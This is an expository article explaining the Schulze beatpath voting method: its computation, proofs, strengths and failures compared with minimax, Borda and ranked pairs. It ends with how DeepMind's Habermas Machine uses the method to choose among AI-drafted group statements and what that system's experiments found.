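# The Schulze (Beatpath) Voting Method and Its Use in AI Preference Aggregation

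## How the Schulze method finds a winner

The Schulze method is a voting rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings of several options. It compares the options two at a time by majority. Where those majorities contradict one another, it uses chains of victories that lead from one option to another. These chains are called beatpaths, so the rule is also known as the beatpath method. Markus Schulze proposed it in 1997. Software projects, political parties and student unions use it in their votes. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements of a group's common ground, uses it to choose among the drafts.

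### Ballots, majorities and cycles

On a ranked ballot a voter lists the options from best to worst. Suppose 21 voters rank three options like this:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A | B | C |
| 8 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

An option has a pairwise majority over another when more voters rank it higher. The 10 voters in the top row and the 3 in the bottom row rank A above B, and the other 8 rank B above A, so A beats B by 13 to 8. B beats C by 18 to 3, and C beats A by 11 to 10.

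A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option by a pairwise majority. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that such an option should be elected. This election has no Condorcet winner because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which is called a majority cycle. Each voter's ranking is consistent, but the cycle arises because different voters make up each majority: the 10 and the 3 prefer A to B, the 10 and the 8 prefer B to C, and the 8 and the 3 prefer C to A.

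Majority rule cannot pick a winner from a cycle, because a majority prefers another option to each choice. If the group picks A, 11 voters would prefer C. If it picks C, 18 would prefer B, and if it picks B, 13 would prefer A. Choosing a winner means overruling one of these majorities, and the voters' rankings alone do not determine which.

### Origin and use

An older rule, minimax, elects the option whose worst pairwise defeat is the weakest. Here it elects A, whose only loss is to C, by 11 votes to 10. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) presents the Schulze method as a slight modification of minimax that answers the standard criticisms of it. One of these criticisms is that adding near-copies of an option can change which kind of option wins. A rule that prevents this satisfies a property called independence of clones.

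Schulze first proposed the method in 1997 to people interested in the mathematics of elections, and subscribers to the Election-Methods mailing list debated it that year and the next. Debian, which develops one of the main versions of the Linux operating system, adopted it in June 2003 by 144 votes to 16. A paper with a full analysis appeared in the journal *Social Choice and Welfare* only in 2011. By then the Wikimedia Foundation had used the method to elect board members, and the Pirate Parties of Sweden and Germany had adopted it. The Spanish town of Silla adopted it for referendums in 2016, and Podemos, a Spanish party with about 520,000 members, has used it since January 2017.

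In the October 2026 version of the paper, Schulze, who invented the method, counts more than 200 organizations that now use it, with more than 4,000,000 members in total. This count is generous, because it includes members of any organization that uses the method somewhere, and many of them may never have cast a Schulze ballot. The paper's list includes Swedish associations that have the method through a decision tool called VoteIT, and two large engineering and computing societies that use it to manage conference reviews.

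### Links, paths and the winner

Each option can be drawn as a point, with an arrow, called a link, from the winner of each pairwise contest to the loser. The link strength is the number of voters on the winning side. The example has three links: A to B with strength 13, B to C with strength 18, and C to A with strength 11.

A path from one option to another is a chain of such links that visits no option twice. Its path strength is the strength of its weakest link. Several paths may lead from a to b, and P[a,b] stands for the strength of the strongest:

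P[a,b] = the largest value, over all paths from a to b, of the smallest link strength on the path.

If no path runs from a to b, P[a,b] is 0. Option a ranks above option b when P[a,b] is greater than P[b,a], and an option wins when no other option ranks above it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it always wins, because no arrow points at it and so no path can reach it.

The strongest paths in the example are these:

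| Pair | Strongest path out | Strength | Strongest path back | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A → B | 13 | B → C → A | 11 |
| A and C | A → B → C | 13 | C → A | 11 |
| B and C | B → C | 18 | C → A → B | 11 |

The method ranks A first, B second and C third, so A wins. Eleven voters preferred C to A, but A has a path to C through B, and at least 13 voters support each link in it. The method overrides the majority for C over A because it is the weakest in the cycle.

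An indirect path can be stronger than a direct victory. *The Axiomatic Approach*, a set of Harvard lecture slides (Procaccia, 2025), gives an example with 30 voters and four options. Option d beats a directly by only 16 to 14, but d also beats b with 18 votes and b beats a with 19, so the path from d to a through b has strength 18. The strongest path from a back to d has strength 17. Option d is the Schulze winner, even though it loses its direct contest with c by 17 to 13.

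### The same ballots under Borda

The Borda count elects a different option from the 21 ballots. It gives an option one point for each option ranked below it on each ballot. A gets 2 points from each of 10 voters and 1 point from each of 3, for a total of 23. B gets 10 + 16 = 26 and C gets 8 + 6 = 14, so B wins.

Adding up each option's votes across its pairwise contests gives the same totals (13 + 10 for A, 8 + 18 for B, 11 + 3 for C) and makes it easier to see why the rules disagree. Under Borda, B's 18-to-3 win over C makes up for its loss to A. Under Schulze, that win does not help B against A, because B's only path to A runs through C and ends with the 11-vote link. Even a 21-to-0 win over C would not make that path stronger.

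Whether A or B should win is part of an old dispute. Only 3 voters put B last, while 8 put A last, which is a reason to elect B. But electing B overrides the 13 voters who prefer A to it, while electing A overrides only the 11 who prefer C to it. Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda began the dispute over elections in which a Condorcet winner exists but another option has a higher Borda score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, it remains unsettled even for those elections, with Steven Brams and Mathias Risse among Condorcet's defenders and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett among Borda's.

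### Measuring strength when ballots are incomplete

The number of voters on the winning side is called winning votes. The method can instead measure a link's strength by its margin, the number of voters on the winning side minus the number on the losing side. When all 21 voters rank every option, a victory with w votes has a margin of 2w − 21, so both measures put the links in the same order and give the same result.

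Winning votes and margins can rank victories differently only when ballots contain ties or unranked options. Schulze treats the options a voter leaves unranked as tied with each other and below every option the voter ranked. Suppose one contest ends 11 to 10 and another ends 9 to 2, with ten voters indifferent. The first victory is stronger by winning votes, but the second is stronger by margins. Schulze's definition allows either, though the model election rules at the end of the paper use margins.

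### Why there is always a winner

Majorities can run in a circle, so one might worry that comparisons between paths can do so too. They cannot. The proof in Schulze starts from an inequality that holds for any three options:

P[a,c] ≥ min(P[a,b], P[b,c]).

Joining the strongest path from a to b to the strongest path from b to c gives a route from a to c that is as strong as the weaker of the two. If the route passes through some option twice, removing the loop leaves a path at least as strong, because dropping links never lowers the minimum link strength.

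Suppose a ranks above b and b ranks above c, meaning that P[a,b] > P[b,a] and P[b,c] > P[c,b]. We claim that a ranks above c.

Take first the case where P[a,b] is at least as large as P[b,c]. The inequality then gives P[a,c] ≥ P[b,c]. Applied to the route from c to b through a, it also gives P[c,b] ≥ min(P[c,a], P[a,b]). But P[a,b] is larger than P[c,b], so the minimum must be P[c,a], and hence P[c,a] ≤ P[c,b]. Put together:

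P[c,a] ≤ P[c,b] < P[b,c] ≤ P[a,c].

If instead P[a,b] is smaller than P[b,c], the same reasoning about the route from b to a through c gives:

P[c,a] ≤ P[b,a] < P[a,b] ≤ P[a,c].

Either way, P[a,c] exceeds P[c,a], so the relation is transitive. It therefore contains no cycles, and because there are finitely many options, at least one has no other option ranked above it.

In 1998, Schulze published this proof that path comparisons cannot cycle, which simplified the method. A definition from October 1997 had discarded the weaker options and restarted the count whenever no option defeated all the others. After the proof, the method could be defined simply by saying that the unbeaten options win.

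### Ties

The Schulze method can produce more than one winner. If three voters rank the options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, then every link and every path has strength 2, so all three options win.

Schulze proves that the winner is unique if no two links are equally strong. Suppose a and b both won. Then P[a,b] = P[b,a], and because all link strengths differ, the strongest paths in the two directions must share the same weakest link, say from c to d. On the path from b to a, every link after d is stronger than this one. So d has a stronger path to a than any path from a to d, which means that d ranks above a, contradicting the assumption that a won. As the number of voters grows, the share of possible elections without a unique winner shrinks toward zero. Exact ties between links are a more practical concern in small groups.

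Ties in the Schulze method are also not always transitive. *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* (Arora, Eppstein and Huynh, 2026) gives an example with four voters, who rank A, B, C; C, A, B; A, C, B; and B, C, A. A beats B by 3 to 1, and the other two contests are drawn. A is tied with C, and C is tied with B, yet A ranks above B. Using one randomly drawn ballot to settle every tied pair can therefore bring back a cycle. The ballot B, C, A, for example, would put B above C and C above A, while A stays above B. Schulze gives a longer tie-breaking procedure that ranks the links themselves, and proves that it avoids such cycles.

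The same example shows that the Schulze method's full output is not always a weak order, meaning a ranking that allows ties, although *Computing the Schulze Method for Large-Scale Preference Data Sets* (Csar, Lackner and Pichler, 2018) describes it as one. Arora and colleagues show that even when all the margins differ, the method guarantees only a single top option and a single bottom option, and can leave the options in between in any partial order. The method is therefore less reliable for ranking all the options than for finding a winner.

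### Computing the result

Nobody needs to list the paths one by one. The standard procedure adapts the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, a textbook method for finding routes through networks. It begins with a table p in which p[j,k] is the strength of the link from j to k, or 0 if j does not beat k. Three nested loops then improve the table:

```
for each option i
    for each option j other than i
        for each option k other than i and j
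            p[j,k] = the larger of p[j,k]
                     and the smaller of p[j,i] and p[i,k]
```

Each update checks whether the path from j to k through i is stronger than the strongest path found so far. In the 21-voter example, the table starts with p[A,B] = 13, p[B,C] = 18, p[C,A] = 11 and zeros elsewhere. With i = A, the path from C through A to B raises p[C,B] from 0 to 11. With i = B, the path from A through B to C raises p[A,C] from 0 to 13. With i = C, the path from B through C to A raises p[B,A] from 0 to 11. The table now holds the six path strengths given earlier, and comparing p[j,k] with p[k,j] for each pair gives the order A, B, C.

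The outermost loop has to run over the intermediate option i. Schulze warns that with any other loop order, a single pass may miss some of the strongest paths.

For C options, the innermost line runs C × (C − 1) × (C − 2) times, which is 24 times for four options and 970,200 times for a hundred. The running time is cubic in C, so doubling the number of options multiplies the work by roughly eight. Filling in the initial table from N ballots takes additional time proportional to N × C².

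Faster methods exist for finding only the winner. *Fine-Grained Complexity and Algorithms for the Schulze Voting Method* (Sornat, Vassilevska Williams and Xu, 2021) presents an algorithm that takes expected time proportional to m² log⁴ m, given the finished table of pairwise results for m options. Arora and colleagues reduced this to m² log m in 2026, although counting the ballots into the table remains the slower step. Csar and colleagues proved in 2018 that finding a Schulze winner belongs to a class of problems that divide well among many processors. Their parallel program processed data sets of up to 18,400 options, built from Spotify's daily music charts, in minutes.

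## What the method guarantees and where it fails

Social choice theorists judge a voting rule by the properties it has on every possible set of ballots. Schulze proves many such properties for the method, and the main ones follow from short arguments about paths:

| Property | What it guarantees | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistency | A Condorcet winner wins. | A path into it would have to end with a victory over it, and there is none. |
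| Smith criterion | The winner comes from the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat every option outside it. | No victory leads into the group from outside, so no path does. |
| Pareto | An option cannot win if every voter prefers some other option to it. | The link against it has the support of every voter, and no path back can be that strong. |
| Monotonicity | The winner still wins if some voters move it up and change nothing else. | Paths out of it can only get stronger, and paths into it can only get weaker. |
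| Reversal symmetry | If one option wins outright, turning every ballot upside down puts it last. | Every path now runs backward with the same strength. |
| Independence of clones | Replacing an option with clones, which every voter ranks next to one another, does not change which group wins. | Each clone has the same links to the other options as the original had. |

Options outside the Smith set cannot influence the choice among those inside it either, because a path that leaves the set cannot return.

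### The kinship with minimax

Minimax, which elects the option whose worst defeat is weakest, is also monotonic and Condorcet-consistent, but it fails the Smith criterion, reversal symmetry and independence of clones. Suppose 10 of 21 voters put an option D first and the other 11 put it last, while X, Y and Z beat one another 14 to 7 in a cycle. D loses all three of its contests, but only by 11 to 10, so minimax elects it. If every voter reverses their ballot, D wins all three contests by 11 to 10 and minimax elects it again. The Schulze method does not elect D from the original ballots, because D beats nothing and so has no path to any other option.

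Minimax compares the defeats of single options, while the Schulze method in effect compares the defeats of groups. A group's strongest defeat is the strongest victory of an outsider over a member. Schulze proves that P[a,b], the strength of the strongest path from a to b, equals the strength of the weakest such defeat among all groups that contain b but not a.

The original 21-voter example, in which A beats B 13 to 8, B beats C 18 to 3 and C beats A 11 to 10, shows how this works. The groups that contain B but not A are {B} and {B, C}. The strongest outside victory over each is A's 13 votes against B, so P[A,B] is 13. The groups that contain A but not B are {A} and {A, C}. The strongest outside victory over {A} is C's 11 votes against A, and the strongest over {A, C} is B's 18 votes against C. P[B,A] is the smaller of the two, 11.

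With three options and no tied contests, minimax and the Schulze method always agree, since both resolve a cycle by disregarding its weakest defeat. With more options they can differ, but Schulze cites random simulations by Wright (2009) in which they agreed in almost 99% of cases. The practical case for the Schulze method, which is more complicated, therefore rests largely on unusual elections, particularly those where someone can add copies of an option.

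### The clone test

Copies are easy to make when the options are texts. Schulze cites a 1969 vote on the name of a merged Canadian city. Polls had shown a majority for "The Lakehead" over "Thunder Bay", but the ballot also offered "Lakehead". Thunder Bay won with 15,870 votes, against 15,302 for Lakehead and 8,377 for The Lakehead.

That vote counted only first choices, but rules that use full rankings can have the same problem. We can replace A in the 21-voter example with three clones, A1, A2 and A3, which every voter ranks together in A's old place, so no voter's preferences among A, B and C change. Seven voters rank the clones A1 > A2 > A3, seven rank them A2 > A3 > A1, and seven rank them A3 > A1 > A2. Each clone then beats one of the other two and loses to the other, always by 14 to 7.

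| Rule | Winner before | Winner after |
|---|---|---|
| Minimax | A, with a worst defeat of 11 | B, with a worst defeat of 13 against 14 for each clone |
| Borda | B, with 26 points against 23 for A | A clone of A, since the clones average 44 points and B has 42 |
| Schulze | A, with paths of 13 against 11 | A clone of A, with paths of 13 against 11 |

The clones hurt A under minimax because they defeat one another more heavily than any rival defeats them. They help A under Borda because each voter who ranks A above B now puts three options above B instead of one, and each clone also gets points for the clones below it. Under Schulze, each clone still has a path of strength 13 to B, and B's strongest path back still ends with C's 11 votes. The three clones tie, so choosing among them requires a tie-break, but B cannot win.

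### Failures that come with majority rule

The method does not satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that removing a losing option never change the winner. In the original example A wins, but if B drops out, C beats A by 11 to 10. No rule that follows the majority when two options remain can avoid this. If such a rule elects B from this cycle, removing C makes A the winner, and if it elects C, removing A makes B the winner. Arrow's impossibility theorem extends the problem to every non-dictatorial rule that respects unanimous preferences.

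The method is also not strategyproof, so voters can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. The 8 voters who rank B, C, A get their last choice when A wins. If all of them swap B and C, C beats both A and B by 11 to 10, and they get their second choice instead. If only 7 of them swap, A and C tie. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, every non-dictatorial rule that always picks a single winner can be manipulated this way in some election, as long as at least three options can win.

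Three further failures are the price of always electing a Condorcet winner.

The Schulze method fails reinforcement, which requires that if two separate groups elect the same option, they also elect it when they vote together. Suppose a second group of 22 voters joins the original 21. Eight of them rank A, C, B, seven rank C, B, A and seven rank B, A, C. In this group A beats C and C beats B, both by 15 to 7, and B beats A by 14 to 8, so A wins here too. But among all 43 voters, B beats A by 22 to 21 and C by 25 to 18, so B wins the combined election as the Condorcet winner even though both groups elected A.

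The Schulze method fails later-no-harm, which requires that adding lower choices to a ballot never hurt the options already on it. This matters when voters may leave options unranked. Suppose 10 voters list only A, 8 rank C > B > A, and 3 rank B > A > C. B beats A by one vote, C beats B by five, and A beats C by five. A wins if the method measures the strength of each victory by its margin. If the 10 voters then add B as their second choice, B beats both A and C and wins instead of their favorite.

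The participation criterion requires that voters never do worse by voting than by staying home. Moulin proved in 1988 that this conflicts with Condorcet consistency. Schulze cites simulations by Xia in which the Schulze method violated the criterion less often than any other Condorcet-consistent method.

### Failures that Condorcet consistency does not force

The participation problem can nevertheless take a severe form under Schulze, in which voters hurt the option they rank first. Consider 19 voters:

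| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 4 | A, D, B, C |
| 6 | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B, D |
| 4 | C, D, A, B |

A wins. Its strongest path to D runs through B and has strength 11, while D's strongest path back has strength 10. Then two more people vote, both ranking A, D, B, C. Their ballots raise D's victory over C from 10 votes to 12. D can now reach A through C with strength 12, while A's strongest path to D still has strength 11. D wins, so by voting, the two voters have replaced their first choice with their second.

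Under minimax with margins, if A is winning, new ballots that rank A first cannot make A lose. Each one lowers every margin against A by one vote and lowers no margin against another option by more than that. Under Schulze, the same ballots can make A lose, because they can strengthen a link between two other options that lies on a path to A.

The method can also fail when an option is added that no voter prefers to the current winner. Schulze gives an election in which this makes a third option win. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise the option with the most first places, would avoid this failure. However, the new winner under Schulze's method cannot be an option that every voter ranks at least as high as the added one, so supporters cannot make an option win by adding a plainly worse version of it.

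### Munger's case for ranked pairs

Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987, is the Schulze method's closest competitor among Condorcet rules. It goes through the pairwise victories from strongest to weakest and keeps each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already kept. In the original 21-voter example, it keeps B over C and A over B, drops C over A, and elects A.

In a passage that Schulze quotes, Munger argues that if a ranking reflects merit, the runner-up should win when the first-placed candidate does not run. Ranked pairs has this property. Munger says beatpath fails it in the worst possible way, because the runner-up can fall to last place among the remaining candidates.

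Schulze replies with a proof that this cannot happen. He takes "second best" to mean an option that only the winner ranks above, and shows that removing a unique winner never makes such an option the unique last. The proof disposes of the fall to last place. It does not rescue the property itself, as an election with 15 voters shows:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | A, D, B, C |
| 4 | B, C, D, A |
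| 3 | C, A, B, D |
| 2 | D, C, A, B |

A beats B with 11 votes, B beats C with 10, C beats A and A beats D with 9 each, and D beats both B and C with 8 each. The Schulze ranking is A, B, C, D. Although D beats B directly, B ranks higher because it has a path of strength 9 to D through C and A. Removing A eliminates that path, and D moves from last place to Condorcet winner because it beats both remaining options. Ranked pairs gives A, D, B, C from the same ballots and puts D first once A is removed.

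Munger's basic complaint is therefore right about the full ranking, but it is no reason to think A was the wrong winner. If a Schulze winner withdraws, the group should recount the ballots without that candidate instead of promoting the runner-up.

Schulze, in turn, criticizes ranked pairs because its ranking can jump. In his example with 23 voters, two links are equally strong. Ranked pairs produces either A, C, D, B or C, D, B, A, depending on which link is considered first, and allows neither of the orders in between. When the Schulze method leaves two rankings possible, it also allows every ranking between them.

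### Near-clones

Independence of clones protects a group only if every single voter keeps its members together. Pierczyński and Szufa (2024), in *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances*, show how little it takes to lose the protection. Alice and Adam belong to one party and Bob to another:

| Share of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 46% | Adam, Alice, Bob |
| 5% | Alice, Bob, Adam |
| 43% | Bob, Alice, Adam |
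| 6% | Bob, Adam, Alice |

Only the 5% in the second row put Bob between Alice and Adam. Alice beats Bob by 51 to 49, Bob beats Adam by 54 to 46, and Adam beats Alice by 52 to 48. The method overrides the weakest majority, Alice's over Bob, and elects Bob. If Adam had not run, Alice would have won. A party primary would not have helped, because Adam would have won it and then lost to Bob.

Pierczyński and Szufa propose rules that take the candidates' alliances as an extra input. That works for parties, which declare their own groupings, but someone has to define the groups in advance. Bob's supporters could also reply that his loss to Alice is the narrowest of the three candidates' losses. In this example, too, a losing option changes the winner, and no rule that follows majorities can prevent that in every case.

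In theory, the guarantee does not extend to options that are almost clones, however close they are. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures closeness by the share of voters who do not rank the two options next to each other. The paper considers a weak requirement that, for at least one of the two options, deleting it does not change whether the winner comes from the pair. Schulze and ranked pairs meet this requirement when there are three options and a single winner. In the example above, deleting Alice leaves Bob the winner.

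With four or more options, both rules can fail it, however small the share. In one of Delemazure's constructions, only 13 of 1,000 voters separate options a and b. Option a wins if both run, but c wins if b drops out, and d wins if a drops out. Here the near-clones help each other, whereas Adam hurt Alice. Such cases require large cycles. Delemazure proves that Schulze meets the weak requirement if the number of voters is odd and the Smith set has at most three options.

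Clones cause fewer problems in real ballots than the theory suggests. Delemazure examined 2,581 sets of rankings from the Habermas Machine experiments, each by five people ranking four AI-written statements. Exact clones appeared in 36.5% of them, compared with 17.3% of random sets of the same size. He also tested near-clones, which are pairs of statements that four of the five people ranked next to each other. For 83% of these pairs under ranked pairs and 71% under Borda, deleting either statement left the winner unchanged or, if the deleted statement had won, made its near-clone the winner. Delemazure did not run Schulze but expects it to behave much like ranked pairs. If it does, exact clones are harmless in such groups, but near-clones still change the result for roughly one pair in six.

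He found no exact clones in 1,070 Scottish local elections, even among candidates of the same party. The formal guarantee therefore almost never applies directly to large electorates, so the relevant evidence is how methods handle near-clones. The ranked pairs method passed the same test for 94% of these close pairs, and Borda passed it for 84%.

### Which clone should win

Independence of clones constrains which group of clones wins, but not which member of that group wins. A stronger property, composition consistency, requires the rule to choose the same winner as it would if voters first chose among the groups and then held a separate election within the winning one.

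*From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) proves that the Schulze method fails composition consistency. In its example, 6 voters rank B, C, A, D; 5 rank D, C, B, A; 2 rank A, D, B, C; and 2 rank A, D, C, B. B and C are clones, and B beats C by 8 to 7, so composition consistency requires B to win alone. But the strongest paths from B to C and from C to B both run through A and D and have strength 9, so B and C tie.

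Schulze nevertheless lists composition consistency among the method's properties. Berker and colleagues study the simple version of the rule, which returns all tied winners, and Schulze agrees that it fails. His claim is about a longer version that breaks ties, partly by drawing voters at random, and outputs a probability for each possible ranking. This version first works out the result among the clones and uses it to order links of equal strength. In the example, D beats B and C with 9 votes each. Since B beats C, the longer version treats D's link to C as stronger than its link to B, so B's path to C outranks C's path to B and B wins.

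The guarantees of ranked pairs depend just as much on how it handles ties. Thomas Zavist and Tideman showed in 1989 that its original version, which returns every option that wins under at least one way of breaking ties, fails even independence of clones. Berker and colleagues prove that ranked pairs satisfies composition consistency if one fixed voter's ballot breaks all ties, but this gives that voter more power than the others.

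Berker and colleagues also offer a remedy for any rule that treats all options alike. It finds the groups of clones on the ballots, runs the rule on the groups, and then again within the winning group. Applied to Schulze, the remedy preserves Condorcet consistency and the equal treatment of voters, but it guarantees monotonicity only for changes that leave the groups of clones intact.

A two-stage count may also be easier to trust. Candidates who care most about their own group have no reason to withdraw under any clone-independent rule, but they may not believe it. Berker and colleagues suggest that this doubt is one reason American parties still hold primaries before the few elections that use such a rule. If the count treats a group as one option before comparing its members, candidates can see that an extra clone cannot cost the group the election.

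## How the Habermas Machine uses the method

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method to count two kinds of election. In the first, a model predicts how each member of a group would rank a set of drafts. In the second, the members themselves rank the winning drafts. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the system and reports tests of it on small groups in the UK. The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who proposed that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

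### One round of deliberation

A round covers one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and takes about 15 minutes. The group usually has five members, who never talk to one another.

1. Each participant has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words.
2. A language model takes in all the opinions and writes 16 candidate group statements, which are texts meant to express what the members can jointly endorse.
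3. A second model, the personalized reward model, predicts how each participant would rank the 16 candidates.
4. The system counts the predicted rankings with the Schulze method and keeps the winner.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners. The participants rank these, and a Schulze count of their real rankings picks the initial group statement.
6. Each participant writes a private critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants vote again.
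7. The participants choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

Participants usually choose among four statements, each the winner of its own simulated election, according to *Habermas Machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the paper's supplement. The experiments used 16 candidates in each election. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) mentions 32, but only as an example.

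### Predicting the ballots

Both models are fine-tuned versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The one that writes the statements has 70 billion parameters and was fine-tuned on statements that earlier participants had rated as high quality. The reward model has 1.4 billion parameters. It takes the question, one person's opinion and one candidate statement, and returns a score. Sorting a person's 16 scores gives their predicted ranking, so a group of five requires 80 scores.

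To train the reward model, the researchers broke earlier participants' rankings into pairs and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If statements s and t have scores r(s) and r(t) for some person, then:

probability that the person prefers s to t = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t) − r(s))).

If two statements have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises that chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made more likely.

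The researchers also asked Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, to predict the rankings without fine-tuning. It did better than chance but significantly worse than the small reward model. Training on how people had ranked such statements evidently mattered more than model size for this task.

The properties of the Schulze method apply to the predicted ballots, which may be wrong. In a group of five, misjudging one person can reverse any 3-to-2 majority. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn that the predictions may also be less accurate for some people, such as those who do not naturally write in standard English. They suggest letting participants see and correct the predictions. The real vote offers some protection, since participants can rank a poor statement last, but they cannot bring back a good draft that the simulated election discarded.

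### Why rankings, and why Schulze

The one reason Tessler and colleagues give for choosing the Schulze method is that its independence of clones keeps very similar statements from splitting the vote. The drafts are likely to be very similar because the same model wrote them all from the same opinions and the system excluded only exact duplicates. However, independence of clones does not guarantee this protection for near-clones.

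The LessWrong explainer gives robustness to strategic voting as a second reason, but this is less convincing. The Schulze method is not strategyproof, and participants cast no ballots in the simulated election, so anyone who wanted to manipulate it would have to write a misleading opinion or critique.

The choice of rankings over scores was a change from an earlier system. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, also generated 16 candidates and predicted how much each person would agree with each one. But they combined the predicted scores with a social welfare function, a formula that turns individual scores into one score for the group:

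W = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)).

Here u₁ to uₙ are the members' scores, and α sets how much extra weight the lowest scores get. With α = 0, W is the average score. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group, so the statement with the highest W is the one whose lowest score is highest. The formula is undefined at α = 1, where the product of the scores replaces it.

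Such a formula makes sense only if one person's score of 5 means the same as another's. Bakker and colleagues assumed this "for simplicity". Tessler, Evans and colleagues call the assumption questionable and add that relying on it may reward people who exaggerate.

Suppose four members score statement X at 5 and statement Y at 6, while the fifth scores X at 6 and Y at 3. Y has the higher average, 5.4 to 5.2. If the fifth member writes a more heated opinion and their predicted scores become 7 for X and 1 for Y, X has the higher average, 5.4 to 5.0. With rankings, Y wins 4 to 1 in both cases. The drawback is that rankings ignore how strongly the fifth member objects, which worries critics who want more protection for minorities.

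Another reason for caution about comparing different members' scores is that the reward models are trained on pairs, which fixes only the differences between one person's scores. Adding 10 to every score for one member would leave all the predictions about that member unchanged, but under a rule that uses the lowest score in the group, that member's scores might then have no effect on the result.

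### Ties in groups of five

With five voters and strict rankings, the winner of each pairwise contest gets 3, 4 or 5 votes. Four statements produce six contests, so at least two victories must be equally strong. Schulze proved that the winner is unique when all victories differ in strength, so his proof never applies to a vote of this size.

A Condorcet winner still wins outright, so ties arise only when the majorities form a cycle. In a cycle of three statements, each person's ranking can agree with at most two of the three victories. With five people, the three strengths therefore add up to at most 10. Each strength is at least 3 because it is a majority, so the only possibilities are 3, 3 and 3, which makes all three statements tie for first, and 4, 3 and 3, which makes two of them tie.

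A cycle of four leaves slightly more room. For a statement to win alone despite losing a contest, it needs a path back to the statement that beat it, and every link on that path must have at least 4 votes. With four statements, this happens in only one pattern:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | W, X, Y, Z |
| 1 | X, Y, Z, W |
| 1 | Y, Z, W, X |
| 1 | Z, W, X, Y |

Z beats W by 3 to 2, but W has a path of strength 4 to Z through X and Y, so W wins. If five people ranked four statements at random, there would be no Condorcet winner about 14% of the time, and only about one in 770 of those cases would fit this pattern.

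In the participants' own votes, the Schulze method almost always either elects a Condorcet winner, as ranked pairs would, or returns a tie. The tie-breaking rule therefore matters more here than the choice between the two methods. The simulated elections allow longer paths, but each of their 120 contests can have only one of three strengths.

Tessler and colleagues do not give a tie-breaking rule in their article. Schulze's full procedure breaks ties partly by drawing ballots at random, which in a small group could let one person decide the outcome. If one of five members drops out, contests can also end 2 to 2. Larger groups would have fewer ties, but Tessler and colleagues tested groups of five at most.

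### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 participants. To compare the system with human mediators, the researchers recruited 439 people in 75 groups and picked one member of each group at random to mediate. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for each of their statements that the group preferred. The other members then saw one statement from the mediator and one from the system, without a critique stage. They preferred the system's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%.

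The system's statements were longer than the mediators', averaging 126 words against 105, but participants endorsed them more strongly even after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative. The panel saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarized the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view. The mediators were not professionals, so the experiment does not show how the system compares with experienced ones.

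The critiques also helped. In three further cohorts, with 1,692 participants and 1,047 rounds, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 68%, 64% and 66% of the time. They might have done so only because it came later and they had put more work into it. To check this, the researchers had another 245 participants write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which had received the critiques. The groups ranked the statements from the version with critiques higher.

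Participants' opinions also moved closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the share of a group that agreed with a position and the share that disagreed, grew by about eight percentage points on average. In the first cohort, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change among 372 people who rated one another's opinions instead of group statements. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the mediation itself may matter more than the AI.

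The system produced similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly, where 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions over three weeks. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change.

### How much weight minorities received

To estimate how much a group statement reflected the majority and the minority, Tessler and colleagues used a model that converts text into a list of 768 numbers. For each question, they drew a line between the lists for "agree" and "disagree" and located every opinion and group statement along it. They then calculated which mixture of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement's position.

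Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. The weight rose to 0.36 in the revised statements, which were written after the critiques. The vote counts everyone equally, so the extra weight probably comes from the critiques. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the initial statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision responds to the objections.

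The measure is rough, since an opinion's position on the line explained only about 41% of the variation in how strongly its author said they agreed or disagreed. It also describes only the text, not its effect on readers, whose views tended to shift toward the majority. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

### How much the voting rule contributes

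Tessler, Evans and colleagues also tested which parts of the system mattered by comparing versions with and without fine-tuning of the model that writes the statements, and with and without the simulated election. They report that the simulated election contributed most to how strongly groups endorsed the statements.

That result measures the combined effect of the reward model and the Schulze count. A version without the election returns a single draft, so the gain may come simply from having 16 drafts and predicting well which ones each person will like. Tessler and colleagues report no test of another voting rule on the same rankings.

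The 2022 system provides some indirect evidence, because choosing among drafts helped it on questions that divided the group. On those questions, every member at least somewhat agreed with its statement in 40.8% of rounds, compared with 31.9% when the same model wrote a statement without the selection step.

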